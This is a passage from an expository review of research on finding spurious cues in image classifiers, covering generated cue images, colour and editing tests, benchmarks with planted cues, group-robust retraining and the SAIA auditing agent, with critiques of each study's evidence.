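fₖ(x) − Σ max{αₗ(x), 0}

where the sum includes only the directions that people marked as spurious. The large gain for the robust ResNet-50, at a cost of 0.6 percentage points in ImageNet accuracy, is good evidence that these directions contributed to its mistakes. It says less about the feeder itself, because a direction can respond to several things. The direction for bird feeders also brought up many photographs of red flowers.

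The gains are much smaller in the other networks, where the researchers had to look for the closest match to each direction in the robust network. The match may be poor, or these networks may spread the same cue over several directions. In either case, if removing a direction had little effect, that wouldn't show that the visible cue is harmless.

### Generating more images of the cue

Searching millions of photographs for a cue takes time, and some cues may be rare. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce images of such cues on demand. They chose six classes from Spurious ImageNet and, for each class, six photographs that fooled all four of their test classifiers. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to associate a made-up identifier with the content of those photographs,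 so that a prompt such as "a photo of a [identifier] flower" produced similar flowers.

They generated 75 images per class without picking the best ones, and counted how many of them the classifiers assigned to that class. The table shows the published percentages, averaged over the six classes.

| Classifier | Spurious ImageNet photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 65% | 86% |
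| ResNet-50, newer weights | 69% | 83% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58% | 92% |

The effect of a cue can vary widely between classifiers. The hummingbird photographs fooled the robust ResNet-50 93% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 33% of the time. Photographs of flags without a flagpole, however, fooled every network at least 94% of the time.

The higher rates for generated images are partly due to how the reference photographs were selected. MaungMaung and colleagues chose photographs that already fooled the four classifiers, then tested the new images on the same four. Testing them on a fifth classifier would have shown whether the images reveal a common weakness or mainly fit these networks. They also don't report removing generated images that contained the predicted object. If the generator drew a gondola among the houses and canals, the test would count a correct prediction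 as a mistake.

The benefit of adding a further training loss, meant to distinguish the cue from ordinary images, is uncertain. The average rate was 91.2% without it and 83.6%, 88.3% or 93.8% with it, depending on the loss's weight. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning, which reached 69.1%, came from also training the part of the generator that processes the prompt.

The generated cues also worked less reliably in new surroundings. MaungMaung and colleagues prompted for images of the flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. The classifiers still tended to choose "hummingbird" when the new background was blurred, but at most one of them did when it was clearly visible. The flower may be enough to produce that label only against a plain background, or the prompt may have changed the flower along with the scene. Either way, a rate measured on close-ups of the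 flower would not predict the rate for images of it in a market.

### Testing colour separately

"Red flower" combines a colour cue with an object cue. When MaungMaung and colleagues recoloured a flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", the prediction changed. The classifier also gave that label to a red bird feeder, but not to a backpack after they transferred the flower's style to it. Colour therefore seems necessary for this flower but not sufficient on every object. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either holds.

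Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, ran a larger colour test. They first searched for images that ResNet-50 classifies as "goldfish", following the classifier's gradients through a compressed representation of images and adding random noise at each step to find varied examples. Nearly all the results contained orange areas, often with a dark spot like an eye. This suggested that the classifier uses colour, but the generated images couldn't show whether it needs colour to classify an image as "goldfish".

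The researchers converted the 50 goldfish photographs in the ImageNet validation set to grey or swapped two of their three colour channels. They did the same for five other classes. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 50.

| Version | Goldfish | Snail | Ox | Broccoli | Cucumber | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 45 | 32 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
| Grey | 34 | 44 | 29 | 44 | 28 | 48 |
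| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 26 | 40 | 25 | 49 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 28 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 26 | 37 | 31 | 49 |

ResNet-50 classified 14 fewer goldfish photographs correctly after their colour was removed. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model misclassified only two of the original photographs, so at most two can have changed from wrong to right. The drop is also larger than in any other class. It doesn't come from a general difficulty with grey photographs, since snails lost only one correct prediction and zebras none.

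ResNet-50 still recognised 34 of the 50 goldfish photographs in grey, so it did not need colour for most of them. Orange nevertheless appeared in nearly all the generated images, which illustrates how a search for high-scoring images can exaggerate a cue's importance.

The channel swaps give more detailed but less certain evidence. An orange fish has a strong red channel, a weaker green one and little blue. Swapping green and blue turns the fish pink, and ResNet-50 still recognised 46 of the photographs. Kıral and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the red channel. However, each swap also changes the background. Swapping red and blue turns the fish blue and blue water orange, so the drop to 31 may be partly due to the water's unusual colour. Recolouring only the fish, and then only the water, would separate the two effects.

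The test also has no photographs of orange things without goldfish, so it can't show whether the colour alone is enough to raise the goldfish score. The auditor could add photographs of orange cloth in an aquarium, with and without the same recolouring, to cover all four combinations of object and colour.

Accuracy hardly changed in any version of the zebra images, which shows only that the classifier doesn't need the original colours. Kıral and colleagues go too far when they suggest that it relies on black and white and not on, for example, green grass. A grey photograph of grass still has the texture of grass, so the classifier could rely on the surroundings without using their colour.

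### Editing one property at a time

A photograph of a snorkel on a towel differs from one of a snorkel in the sea in many ways, such as the lighting and the camera angle. An editing tool can start from the same picture for both cells, so that most of these differences disappear and fewer images are needed. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, built a method called DiffEx around such edits. A model that reads both images and text first lists visible properties for a subject, from general ones such as "beard" to particular styles of beard. A diffusion-based editor then adds each property s to N pictures, and the classifier C scores the results:

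f(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ C(g(xᵢ, s))

where g(xᵢ, s) is picture xᵢ after the edit. Because every property starts from the same pictures, the one with the highest average has also raised the score most. DiffEx keeps the best general properties and tries their subtypes, which saves it from testing every combination.

The paper also describes an earlier method, StylEx, which measures the average absolute change in the logit. This measure can be misleading when edits are imprecise. If an edit raises the logit by 1 in half the pictures and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average absolute change is 1 although the average effect is zero. Reporting the signed average as well would reveal this.

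In a cat-versus-dog classifier, adding a collar raised the "dog" score. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often in the training photographs. This is plausible, and photographs of cats with and without collars would be a simple way to check it.

Kazimi and colleagues also edited two properties at once. In a classifier that estimates age, changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone had little effect, but changing both made the person appear much younger. The two edits may interact, but probabilities can show the same pattern without an interaction. Suppose each edit adds 2 to the log-odds, and the original probability is 0.01. Either edit alone raises it to 0.07, and both together raise it to 0.36. The auditor would need to compare the log-odds to tell an interaction from an effect of the probability scale.

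An edit can also change parts of the image it wasn't meant to change. Fifty people rated how well DiffEx's edits left everything else unchanged, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that unintended changes may affect the classifier's scores. The same caution applies to the DiG-IN photograph in which removing the sand also slightly altered the crab.

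The auditor can use a control edit to estimate how much the editing itself changes the score. For the snorkel, the tool could replace the sea with dry sand in one set of copies and with a different stretch of sea in another. If the dry sand lowers the average probability by 0.55 and the new sea lowers it by 0.10, editing may account for about 0.10 of the fall, leaving 0.45 for the loss of water. The auditor should also check that the tube looks the same in every copy, since the tool may remove it along with the water.

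In most of these methods, someone names a cue and then edits images to test it. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the cue from edits that have already changed a decision. It first creates many counterfactuals, which are altered versions of individual images that receive a different prediction. Vision-language models then describe what changed between each original and its altered version, and the method combines these local descriptions into general explanations. Finally, it measures the causal effect of each proposed explanation on the classifier's decision. Zablocki and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric shapes, and on celebrity faces and driving scenes.

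The final stage matters because a description may name the wrong part of a change. If a counterfactual removes the sea and also blurs the tube, a language model will probably mention the sea, although the blur may have changed the prediction. Testing "sea" on other images, with other edits, could reveal the mistake. DEXTER and UNBOX begin with less information because a high-scoring image has no altered version to compare it with.

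### What happens when words are added to a prompt

DEXTER's added-cue test also changes a cue, but in the prompt rather than in a finished image. Adding phrases from DEXTER's bias reports to plain prompts raised the average success rate over 30 classes by about 16 percentage points.

Carnemolla and colleagues call the explanations "strongly grounded" because the cue helped or made no difference in 27 of the 30 classes. But in seven of those 27, the plain prompt already succeeded every time, so the cue could not have raised the rate. Among the 21 classes with room to improve, the average gain was large, at nearly 24 points, but more than half of the total gain came from four classes (miniskirt, hockey puck, snorkel and space bar).

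This test is hard to interpret because the object's name stays in the prompt, and the added words may lead the generator to draw the object more clearly, as the sharks may have done for the snorkel. The rise for "puck" from 0 to 79 may mean that the classifier recognises the rink and the players, or that the plain prompt didn't make the generator draw a hockey puck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier ignores hockey rinks and recognises 80% of visible pucks. If the plain prompt produces a visible puck in 5% of images and the longer prompt in 95%, the success rate rises from 4% to 76%, which is almost the published increase. It is also plausible that the classifier does rely on the rink, since a real puck is tiny and ImageNet's photographs often don't show one after cropping.

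Other prompts have the same weakness. "Dark glasses" could mean drinking glasses, but adding facial hair and an older man to the prompt makes it clear that they are eyewear. This addition raised the count from 8 to 20. Adding a silver compass pendant raised the count for "magnetic compass" from 6 to 26, but it also put a second compass in the prompt. Adding the words "various types of boots" raised the count for "cowboy boot" by 13 images.

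These phrases follow from the instructions that Carnemolla and colleagues gave the language model. The model had to extract up to five phrases describing visible features that the report linked to the classifier's decision. These could be objects, attributes, backgrounds or actions, and the model didn't have to leave out parts of the object. The test can therefore support the claim that the reports contain useful visual information, but it doesn't separate core features from spurious ones.

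A fall in the count is just as ambiguous. Carnemolla and colleagues treat the drop for "rifle" as the only clear failure of a report. But the people in dark clothing may have hidden the rifle or made it smaller, so the drop doesn't show that the classifier ignores dark clothing.

The four-cell test could resolve much of this. For "puck", the auditor would generate pucks on ice, pucks on a plain table, hockey players without a puck, and tables with neither. People who don't know the classifier's scores would check each image and move it to the cell that matches what it shows. If hockey scenes without a puck often score highly, the rink or the players are enough to produce a high score. If pucks score as highly on the table as on the ice, the longer prompt probably helped because it made the generator produce a puck.

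## Tests on classifiers whose hidden cue is known in advance

If an auditor concludes that ResNet-50 recognises snorkels by the water, nobody can look up whether that is correct. Researchers therefore plant a cue themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a classifier, confirm that it uses the mark, and then test whether an explanation method finds it.

The method can miss a planted cue that the classifier relies on, or raise a false alarm by reporting a cue the classifier doesn't use. Measuring false alarms also requires a classifier trained on the same images without the mark.

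In these tests, only the planted cue is known in advance. A classifier may also pick up other cues from the same images, so a reported cue that nobody planted is not necessarily a false alarm.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in three kinds of classifier. One estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, one graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and one recognised ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with a single class.

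To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers took images without it that the network assigned to other classes. They added the cue and measured how often the prediction changed to the planted class j:

P(prediction with the cue = j | prediction without it ≠ j)

The researchers called a network spurious if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. This check resembles part of the four-cell test, but it is easier because the researchers know exactly what to add. The planted cues were also unusually strong. The hospital tag predicted its class perfectly, whereas most of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show no bird feeder.

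The researchers tested four kinds of pixel heatmap, but not Grad-CAM. The simplest shows the gradient of the class output with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. The fourth was guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier randomization tests.

SSIM measures the similarity between maps, where 1 means identical. The table gives results for the hospital tag, with hand X-rays before the slash and dogs after it. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

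| Heatmap | Spurious network compared with ideal map | Normal network compared with ideal map | Spurious and normal networks compared on untagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.64 |

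When the image contained a tag, the spurious network's maps usually highlighted it. The normal network's maps often did too, although that network did not use the tag. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient maps were even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious network's (0.71). An auditor who saw a highlighted tag on a dog photograph would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the classifier used it.

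The last column covers an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the cue in this case. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only around 0.4, which they regard as weak. The maps evidently differed, but the table doesn't include the similarity between the maps of two normal networks trained separately. If that were also about 0.4, the difference wouldn't alert the auditor to a hidden cue.

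All four methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

They also tested two methods that don't produce heatmaps. TCAV needs example images of a concept, such as hospital tags. It finds a direction in the network's activations that separates these examples from other images, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class logit. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. However, it can test only concepts the auditor thinks of. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if a given training image were removed. Influence functions returned tagged training images when the test image had a tag, so the auditor again had to know which test image to pick.

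### What people conclude with and without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one type of explanation, and said whether they would recommend the classifier on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a hint about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

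| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Spurious, no hint | Normal, hint | Spurious, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the spurious classifier, and only when they had a hint. Even without a hint, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3 and left the rating of the normal one at 4. Participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong without being sure enough to reject the classifier. But a one-point difference in medians may not mean much, because participants who had a hint but no explanation preferred the spurious classifier.

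*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply from the same year, suggests that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. It replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each of three planted cues, the researchers trained 100 networks with the cue and 100 without it, on pictures of simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks to tell which had the planted cue. The researchers then tested it on the other 60, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

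It was right from heatmaps 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. It was right 84%, 90% and 86% of the time, respectively, on pictures of the planted class that did not contain the cue. The explanations therefore held information about the cue even when it was absent, the case Adebayo and colleagues considered hardest.

This is consistent with the study with people. Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to human users, and their second classifier had examples from 70 spurious and 70 normal networks, while an auditor with a single classifier has no comparable set.

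The reply also gives reason to doubt SSIM as a measure. In its tests on simple pictures, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scored 1. The problem may be smaller for photographs, since Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.005 between random natural images. Even so, comparing the columns in the first table is safer than reading any one value as high or low.

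DEXTER and UNBOX generate images, so the auditor doesn't need to supply one that contains the cue. But the search still has to find the cue, and someone then has to recognise it among everything else in the images.

### Age classifiers with a planted gender imbalance

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's written reports on networks trained to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of over 100,000 faces balanced across seven demographic groups. One ResNet-18 was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each class. Another was trained on more men than women in the younger class and more women than men in the older one, so gender predicted age in its training data.

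As with the ImageNet classes, each report was based on GPT-4o mini's captions of 50 generated images. All four overall verdicts fit the training data. The reports call both classes biased or possibly biased for the imbalanced network, and neither clearly biased for the balanced one.

The details are less convincing. In the report on people in their twenties from the imbalanced network, the planted cue comes last and is described only as a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". Before that, the report lists two alleged biases that nobody planted, one towards light and medium brown skin and another towards facial features that the media idealise.

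The network may have learned a link between skin tone and age by accident, but the captioning instructions could also explain the result. GPT-4o mini was instructed to describe the ethnicity and age of any person in the image, and the instructions didn't cover gender, so skin tone was likely to come up often whether or not it affected the network. Changing the skin tone in a set of faces and comparing the scores would show whether the network uses it.

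The other report on the imbalanced network mentions gender more directly, citing a "predominance of female subjects". It also notes that many people in the images look young, although the network assigned them to the older class, and attributes this to social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned to associate women with the older class, so it could classify a young woman as being in her fifties. If so, the captions contained good evidence of the planted cue and the language model misinterpreted it. Possibly the generator also draws people younger than the prompt implies.

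One hundred Mechanical Turk workers rated the reports from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated them too, and the researchers measured how similar each report was to one written from captions of the training photographs.

| Report | Workers | GPT-4 | Similarity to report from training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties, too many men | 4.20 | 4.29 | 0.92 |
| Twenties, balanced | 3.89 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
| Fifties, too many women | 4.10 | 4.63 | 0.91 |
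| Fifties, balanced | 3.88 | 4.19 | 0.91 |

The workers knew what the bias was before they read the reports. For example, the researchers told them that a gender bias had been introduced by including too many men, and asked whether the description identified it accurately. A reader who knows this will notice one sentence about men among several about skin and faces, and the report with that sentence got the workers' highest rating. The ratings show that people can match a report to a bias they already know about, but not that they would find the bias by reading the report. The researchers could test this by giving people the two reports on the same class, without labels, and asking which network had the imbalance.

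Carnemolla and colleagues call the ratings from GPT-4 and the workers statistically equivalent, but they allowed a difference of up to 0.5 points, and the overall averages, 4.48 and 4.01, differ by 0.47. The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two reports on the same age group, written by the same model in the same format, would probably be similar even if their claims about gender conflicted.

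The researchers don't report how much the imbalanced network relied on gender, either. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that adding the tag changed the prediction. A comparable check here would be to edit faces to look more male or female and count how many the network then classifies differently. If the network had learned only a weak link to gender, a description that mentions men only slightly might be accurate.

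### Words for birds and blond hair

Two other datasets each contain a well-known spurious feature. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can use gender as a clue.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER four times per class to find one word each time, excluding words it had already found. For CelebA, they ran it only on the blond class.

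| Class | Words |
|---|---|
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| Blond | woman, person, head, girl |

None of the eight words for birds names a bird. This is a clear success for DEXTER, because the search found the planted backgrounds without using any photographs. But a two-class classifier has to assign every picture to one of its classes. The word "lake" therefore shows that the background decides the class when the picture may contain no bird, but not how much the background matters when a duck is clearly visible. For blond hair, "woman" and "girl" point to gender, while "person" and "head" could describe almost any picture in CelebA.

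For UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues instead started the search from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity". Whenever an image had a high probability for the target class, the vision-language model LLaVA listed five things visible in it. The researchers then ranked these descriptors by how often they appeared. "Branch" stood out for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

This differs from the ordinary UNBOX search, which scores each word on a separate image. LLaVA can describe details that the prompt doesn't mention, so the procedure can pick up a background that the generator added. It can also pick up details that the generator tends to add whatever the classifier, so "branch" is weak evidence that the classifier relies on branches unless it is compared with a count of branches in bird images generated without the classifier.

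### Retraining with the words as group labels

Both teams then used their words to train a better classifier. CLIP turns the words for each class, and every training photograph, into vectors. The average of a class's word vectors represents the typical setting of that class. If a photograph of a duck is closer to the average of "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" than to the average of the water words, the procedure labels it as a waterbird on land. This divides the photographs into four groups, two for each kind of bird.

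Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which allows a classifier to neglect rare groups. If waterbirds on land make up 5% of the photographs, a classifier that gets 60% of them and 99% of the others right still has an average accuracy of 97%. The method used here, group distributionally robust optimization (DRO), instead minimises the loss Lᵍ of whichever group g is doing worst:

min_θ max_g Lᵍ(θ)

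where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

The table also includes two methods that find groups from photographs. B2T takes keywords from captions of misclassified images, and LADDER uses a language model to propose biases from predictions with low confidence. The figures are percentages, with worst-group accuracy before the slash and average accuracy after it.

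| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 |
| DRO with true groups | 89.9 / 91.5 | 90.0 / 93.3 |
| DRO with B2T groups | 90.7 / 92.1 | 90.4 / 93.2 |
| LADDER | 92.4 / 93.1 | 89.2 / 89.8 |
| DRO with DEXTER groups | 90.5 / 92.0 | 91.3 / 91.7 |
| DRO with UNBOX groups | 88.6 / 91.0 | 90.0 / 90.9 |

Retraining the classifier with the words from DEXTER and UNBOX raises worst-group accuracy by 26 to 44 percentage points, about as much as retraining with the true group labels. Average accuracy falls by three to six points because the retrained classifier relies less on the background, which usually indicates the correct class.

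The small differences between the better methods are weak evidence of differences in the quality of the words. DEXTER's result on CelebA is 1.3 points higher than the result with the true groups, even though groups based on words can hardly be more accurate than the true ones. Chance could easily explain this gap, because the result with the true groups had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Retraining doesn't require very accurate groups either. Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's groups with the true ones using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included members. DEXTER scored 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other, and B2T's scores were almost identical. If groups with this many errors work as well as the true labels, a good result after retraining is weak evidence that the words are exactly right.

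Only the search for words needs no data, although both papers mark their methods as needing none. Retraining uses the training photographs and their class labels to produce a new classifier. It tests whether the words can sort photographs into useful groups, not whether the original classifier responded to them. Someone who had never seen the original classifier could guess "forest" and "sea" from the names of the two classes, and these words would probably sort the photographs just as well.

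The retraining results are therefore only indirect evidence about the original classifier. The low worst-group accuracy after ordinary training is more direct evidence, because a classifier that recognises 97.3% of birds overall but only 62.6% in its worst group must be using something that differs between the groups. The researchers built Waterbirds so that this would be the background.

### An agent that tests its own conclusions

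*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a system that experiments on a classifier more deliberately. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the name of the target object and writes small programs to test the classifier. These programs can submit images for scoring, retrieve the highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, generate images from prompts, edit existing images, and summarise what several images have in common. Like UNBOX, SAIA uses only the classifier's output, but its language model can also take the images as input.

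Suppose the target is a vase. SAIA might find that the highest-scoring photographs contain flowers, hypothesize that flowers raise the score, edit a photograph to replace them, and compare the scores. It continues until it settles on a description such as "relies on flowers".

SAIA then tests the description on new images. Another instance of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high, all with a vase and flowers, and ten for images that should score low, with a vase but no flowers. A diffusion model generates the images and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA examines the images that contradicted the prediction and starts another round of experiments.

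In one case, SAIA first concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. In the test, images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whether or not they showed a classroom. SAIA then investigated interaction with children instead.

It runs for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. A full run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics card, with the language model running elsewhere. This is cheaper than a full UNBOX search, though UNBOX starts without the class name.

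Because both sets of test images contain the object, SAIA measures what the cue adds when a vase is present. It doesn't test whether flowers alone would be enough. High-scoring UNBOX images without the object provide evidence on that question, so the two methods could complement each other.

### How SAIA did on 130 planted models

To measure SAIA's success, Li and colleagues built 130 models to rely on 18 kinds of planted cue. One model gives higher scores to red buses, and others to birds on a beach, keyboards that someone is typing on, or aprons worn by women. The researchers gave some models unusual cues, such as aprons worn by men, to test whether SAIA only reports familiar stereotypes.

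The researchers didn't train these models on biased photographs. They joined two existing networks with a rule. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for the object. If it finds none, the model returns a low random score. If it does, a second network checks for the planted attribute. This is usually SigLIP, which compares images with text, or a FairFace network for gender and age. With O(x) as the detector's score for image x, the output is

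O(x) if the attribute is present

(1 − α) O(x) if it is absent

where α is the strength of the reliance. The paper describes α inconsistently, but its results make sense with this version. For a bird with a detector score of 0.8, removing the beach lowers the output to 0.4 if α is 0.5, and to 0.08 if α is 0.9.

These models are artificial in ways that affect what the test can show. Each relies on one nameable attribute that SigLIP or the FairFace network can detect, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine dozens of weak cues, some of which have no name. The correct answer also depends on how the second network classifies images. If SigLIP classifies a riverbank as a beach, a "beach" model will also give higher scores to objects on riverbanks. Most importantly, the planted attribute never produces a high score without the object, so the benchmark doesn't include classifiers like those that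 label an empty bird feeder "hummingbird".

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. One described the highest-scoring images without running experiments. Another, based on an earlier agent called MAIA, ran experiments but didn't test its conclusion. The third ran ten such agents and kept the best description. They used each description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then counted how many predictions were right. SAIA's results improved from round to round, ended clearly above those of all three alternatives and came close to those of the true description.

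SAIA has an advantage on this measure because it revises its description until it passes a very similar test. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4 saw the true description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. It chose SAIA's description over the alternatives in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Testing the conclusion therefore seems to help, but much less than the prediction results suggest.

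SAIA also receives something like the hint in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Its instructions list kinds of bias to consider, including setting, race, gender and age. The examples they give are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. The biases planted in the classifiers are of much the same kinds. SAIA might do worse on a cue that its instructions don't suggest, such as a hospital tag.

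The method did less well on models with unusual gender and age preferences than on those with familiar ones, though it improved over the rounds on both. The researchers attribute the difference to the language model's expectations. The gap supports the concern that a language model tends to find the cues it would have guessed anyway, and the improvement suggests that testing the conclusion partly corrects this. The generator may also contribute, since some of the unusual combinations may be harder for it to draw.

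Ten further models had two planted attributes. In five, both had to be present, as with a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and in the other five, either one was enough. The table gives the number of models for which each agent found neither, one or both.

| Agent | Needs both: neither / one / both | Accepts either: neither / one / both |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA-style | 1 / 4 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| SAIA | 0 / 1 / 4 | 3 / 1 / 1 |

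SAIA is much better than the simpler agent when the model needs both attributes, though this comparison covers only five models. When either attribute is enough, SAIA mostly fails. Li and colleagues suggest that it stops once it has found one attribute, but this could explain only one of its four incomplete answers, because in the other three it found neither. More likely, it fails because removing one attribute has no effect while the other remains. If SAIA moves a wooden bench from the beach to a garden, the score stays high, so the beach seems irrelevant. For one such model, it reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings, which is close to wood but leaves out the beach.

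### When the image generator fails or is biased

Li and colleagues also sabotaged the generator by replacing SAIA's prompt with an empty one in half of the calls, so the resulting images had nothing to do with the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and changed its approach or ignored the images. UNBOX's language models couldn't do this because they don't receive the images.

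In another test, the target model preferred ties worn by men. Whenever SAIA asked for "a person", the researchers changed this to "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the planted preference every time, but it took more rounds when the generator favoured men. This is expected if the generator's bias hides the cue, since a preference for men is hard to notice when nearly every picture shows a man. SAIA can get around this by asking for a woman or editing a photograph. The test shows that an agent can overcome a biased generator, but it covered only one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

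### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also investigated two networks with no planted cue, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP's score is the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 detects objects for autonomous driving. According to SAIA, CLIP gives higher scores to teachers in classrooms and to scientists in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8 detects pedestrians with higher confidence near crosswalks, and cyclists with higher confidence from behind or at 45 degrees.

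Li and colleagues had no planted cue to compare these findings with, so they checked them on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average score with the attribute, then, after the slash, the average score without it.

| Target | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
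| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in photographs as in generated images, which the researchers regard as strong support, but their sizes vary widely. The difference for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 in generated images to 0.01 in photographs, which is too small to mean much without a measure of chance variation. The difference for pedestrians doubles from 0.21 to 0.42.

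The pedestrian result would matter most in practice, because people also cross roads where there is no crosswalk. But in real photographs, pedestrians on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera and less often hidden behind parked cars, and either difference could make them easier to detect. Painting out the crosswalk while leaving the pedestrian untouched would show whether the crosswalk itself affects detection.

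The findings about teachers and scientists are less worrying. A teacher outside a classroom often looks like anyone else, so the classroom is reasonable evidence, just as a flame is reasonable evidence of the matchstick it hides. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge whether a cue is reasonable.
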